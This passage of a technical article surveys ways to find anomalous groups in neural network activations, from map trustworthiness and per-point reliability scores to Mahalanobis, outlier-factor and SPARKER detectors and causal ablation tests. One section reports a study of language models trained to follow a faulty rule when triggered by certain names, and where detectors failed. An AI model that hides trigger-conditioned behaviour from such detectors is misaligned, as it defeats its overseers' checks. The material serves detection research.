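N is the number of points and k the number of neighbours considered. Uₖ(i) contains the points that are among the k nearest to i on the map but not in activation space, and rᵢⱼ is the rank of j among i's neighbours in activation space. Vₖ(i) contains the points that are among the k nearest to i in activation space but not on the map, and r̂ᵢⱼ is j's rank among i's neighbours on the map. With k = 15, a point's 20th nearest neighbour in activation space adds 20 − 15 = 5 to the first sum if it appears among the point's 15 nearest on the map. The fraction in front scales the result so that a perfect score is 1.

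A high trustworthiness score for a whole map can hide an island that exists only on the map. Suppose the map of 10,000 points is perfect except that the 60 island points are unrelated to one another. Each has 15 false neighbours, whose ranks in activation space average about 5,000. The sum is then roughly 60 × 15 × 5,000 = 4.5 million, and the fraction in front of it is about 2/(3 billion). Trustworthiness falls by only 0.003, to 0.997, but it would be about 0.5 if calculated for the island's points alone.

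Both scores also use ranks instead of distances, so they would be the same for a strongly separated group and its impostor. Neither penalises a layout for drawing a remote outlier right beside its nearest neighbours.

Choosing the settings that maximise trustworthiness can produce a layout that fits noise. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* compared t-SNE layouts of gene activity data with the full data and with a cleaner signal extracted from that data. Trustworthiness peaked at a perplexity of 50 when measured against the full data and 60 when measured against the signal. For UMAP, the best number of neighbours was 190 for the full data and 300, the highest value tested, for the signal.

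### Reliability scores for single points

Scores for individual points show where a layout goes wrong. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* compares each point's neighbours before and after the layout and flags points whose neighbours have changed too much. DynamicViz, another method, repeats the layout on resampled data and measures how much each point's distances to its neighbours vary.

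Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, instead calculate where the layout would put a slightly different input. They keep all the other dots fixed and find the best position for the changed one, which reveals sudden jumps. In one test, they moved a new point from the centre of one cloud to the centre of another that overlapped it. About halfway across, a step of 1% of the distance made its dot jump from one clump to the other. The gap between the clumps on the map therefore didn't correspond to a gap in the data.

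The perturbation score measures how far a dot moves when its input changes moderately along one of the main directions of the data. A high score means the dot could almost as easily have landed in a different cluster. The singularity score measures how strongly the dot responds to an extremely small change, and is high where the layout has broken into spurious fragments. High singularity scores scattered all over a t-SNE plot suggest the perplexity is too low. With a suitable perplexity, they occur mostly at the edges of clusters.

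In a test with 1,000 points on a Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, t-SNE wrongly tore the sheet in two. The perturbation scores marked the points along the tear, while scDEED and a similar method called EMBEDR marked most of the points as unreliable. DynamicViz marked the tear and both ends of the roll. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced the perturbation scores, which were designed to find errors like a visible tear in an artificial sheet.

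In a harder test with unfamiliar images, Liu, Ma and Zhong showed photographs of textures to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and t-SNE placed some of them inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. Within these three clusters, the perturbation score distinguished the textures from ordinary images with an average AUC of 0.75. The score is useful for deciding which images to look at first, but it would still rank many textures below ordinary photographs.

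Computing the exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point on a laptop for a dataset of 5,000 images. At that speed, scoring a 60-point island would take about 35 minutes, and scoring all 5,000 images would take two days. An approximation reduces the time to about 7 seconds per point, and adding a quick screening step that picks out the points most likely to score high reduces the average to about half a second. The method assumes that changing one input hardly affects the other dots. On the datasets tested, removing a point changed the rest of the layout by about 3% to 7%, but the assumption would fail for a poison point like the one that broke up two t-SNE clusters.

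### Looking at the inputs

Once the measurements support a group, the investigator has to find out what its members have in common. It helps to mix the 60 images with 60 others from the same class and have somebody record their features without knowing which are which, because a pattern noticed in the island may be just as common elsewhere. File names, sources, dates and exact copies are also worth checking, since they often explain a group more simply than anything the network has learned.

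Investigators should count how often the suspected cue appears inside and outside the island. Suppose 45 of the 60 images in the island have a watermark, compared with 200 of the other 9,940. That is 75% inside and 2% outside. But more than four fifths of the watermarked images are outside the island, so the watermark alone doesn't explain why an image belongs to it. Perhaps the watermark matters only when it is in one corner or against a white background.

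### Anomaly scores without a map

Several scores measure how unusual a vector is directly in activation space, so they don't depend on the map's layout. The simplest is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, where a larger distance means a more isolated vector. The choice of k determines how large a group the score can detect. In a tight cluster of 60 vectors, each has 59 close neighbours, so its score is low at k = 15. At k = 60, at least one of the neighbours must lie outside the cluster, so the score is high if the cluster is far from other vectors.

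The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector x lies from the average μ, relative to the spread in each direction:

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A vector that differs from the average by 10 on only the first neuron has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is unremarkable. The same difference on only the second neuron gives a distance of 10. The measure treats the data as one elliptical cloud, so it can miss an anomaly in an empty region between two classes. Measuring from each class's own average reduces this problem.

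The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. If a point's neighbours are typically 2 away from it, while their own neighbours are only 0.5 away, the factor is roughly 4. In a sparse cluster where everything is 2 apart, the factor is about 1. This lets the method detect a stray point beside a dense cluster without flagging every member of a sparse one. But like the k-th neighbour distance, it can miss an entire isolated cluster if k is smaller than the number of points in that cluster.

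### How well do the detectors work?

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested such scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer as well as possible when a prompt contained one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They trained the detectors on normal behaviour, using easy questions with four names from the first group. They then tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty mode on harder questions with names the detectors had not seen.

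The results depended strongly on the task. For arithmetic, average AUCs were between 0.86 and 0.97. Llama had also learned the faulty behaviour on questions about city populations and on judging sentiment, but the detectors' average AUCs for these tasks were only 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. No detector worked well for every model and task. Averaged over the tasks, the local outlier factor did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.82 for Mistral and 0.76 against 0.74 for Llama.

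Using several scores can add little protection, because different scores may succeed and fail on much the same cases. Results from the local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97. A score that counted newly active sparse autoencoder features had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance. Scores based on attributions were more independent and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation-based scores detected nothing, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

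In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob. The detectors generally did better on that version, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors were picking up the unfamiliar name instead of the faulty reasoning. A detector can therefore score well on a planted anomaly without detecting the intended fault.

### Anomalies that are not far from anything

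Distance scores work poorly when each anomalous input lies among normal ones. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) developed SPARKER for this case in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*. It compares the data with a reference sample known to be free of anomalies and looks for regions that contain more points than expected. If the expected count in a region is 10 of 1,000 points and the actual count is 40, the region has 4 times the expected density, even if none of the 40 looks odd alone.

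SPARKER uses a few bell-shaped detectors, five by default in high-dimensional data. They start wide to explore the whole space, then narrow during training as they move towards regions with more points than expected. They also compete, which discourages them from all settling on the same anomaly. The SPARKER paper estimates how large a result chance could produce by running the entire procedure on 300 resampled datasets without anomalies. This largely avoids double dipping, because every run includes the search for a suspicious region.

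One experiment tested SPARKER on samples of 1,000 lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* with lines written by Llama 3 70B mixed in. A separate language model represented each line by 384 numbers. The generated lines overlapped with Dante's on a PCA plot but were separate from them on a plot of SPARKER's two most active components. When 5% of the lines were generated, SPARKER detected the contamination in almost every sample, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Its detection rate was at least five times that of the other methods tested.

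The highest-scoring lines also showed what was wrong. Many began with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a construction that never occurs in the poem. Others repeated "E come quei che" ("and like those who"), which Dante did use, but Llama kept generating new continuations for it.

The comparison between the two plots favors SPARKER, because its components were trained to find differences from the reference and PCA's were not. The vectors were also sentence embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show that such lines would appear in a model's own layers. The most important limitation is that SPARKER needs a clean reference sample, which an investigator who suspects contaminated training data may not have.

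### Changing the suspected cause

Even a real group with an obvious common cue may not affect the network's answers. To find out whether it does, the investigator has to change something and observe the result.

The most direct test is to add the suspected cue to ordinary inputs or remove it from suspicious ones, as in the patch tests on activation atlases. If adding a watermark changes many answers to "garbage truck", while a random patch of the same size changes few, the watermark influences the network. If removing the watermark makes no difference, it may have no effect on the network, or the rest of the image may be enough to produce the same answer. Adding and removing it across many images helps distinguish these explanations.

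For cues that are hard to edit, such as a writing style, the investigator can ablate a direction in activation space, as Anders and colleagues did for the plasters in photographs of skin lesions. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points from the average ordinary activation towards the average activation in the island, and let m be the average of h · u for ordinary inputs. The activation vector h becomes

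h′ = h − (h · u − m)u

For example, if h is (4, 3), u is (0.6, 0.8) and m is 0.8, then h · u is 4.8. Subtracting 4u gives (1.6, −0.2), which has the ordinary value of 0.8 along u and is otherwise unchanged. If such edits change the network's answers much more than equally large changes along a random direction, the network uses something in the direction of u. That may not be the suspected cue, because one direction can carry several kinds of information. An average of 60 vectors is also noisy, so it's better to calculate u from half of the island and test it on the other half.

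Retraining without the group tests whether those examples caused the behaviour. The investigator removes the 60 inputs, trains the network again and compares it with networks trained after removing 60 random inputs of the same class. Each version needs several runs with different seeds, because networks trained on the same data can still differ. If the watermark stops influencing the answers only in the networks trained without the group, the network learned to use it from those examples. If nothing changes, there may be enough watermarked images elsewhere in the training data for the network to learn the same association. This test takes the most computation of the three, but it is the only one that links a behaviour to particular training data.

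### When does a map add something to a list?

A ranked list of scores is usually the better starting point for finding single strange inputs, but a map is more useful when the anomaly is a group. The members of a tight group can all have unremarkable scores because each has many close neighbours. Clustering the vectors could also find the group, but the investigator would have to decide which of perhaps hundreds of clusters to examine. On a map, the investigator can notice that one group of speed limit signs lies apart from the others without having defined that kind of anomaly in advance. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) argue similarly in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that maps of cells can show meaningful neighbourhoods and classes.

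Maps and anomaly scores also work well together. *Astronomaly* (2020), a tool for finding unusual objects in astronomical data, colours each dot on a t-SNE plot by its anomaly score and displays the object when the user clicks on it. With network activations, such a plot could show that 40 of the 50 highest-scoring inputs are close together, so they probably share one explanation. It could also show a high-scoring input in the middle of an ordinary cluster, which the layout alone would have hidden.

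It's harder to say how much a map helps people in practice. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues report promising results from a user study of their software for inspecting t-SNE plots, but a tool can make a plot easier to interpret without helping anyone find more anomalies than a list would. Researchers could test this directly by planting known anomalies in a dataset, giving some people a map and others a ranked list, and counting the anomalies and false alarms each group reported.
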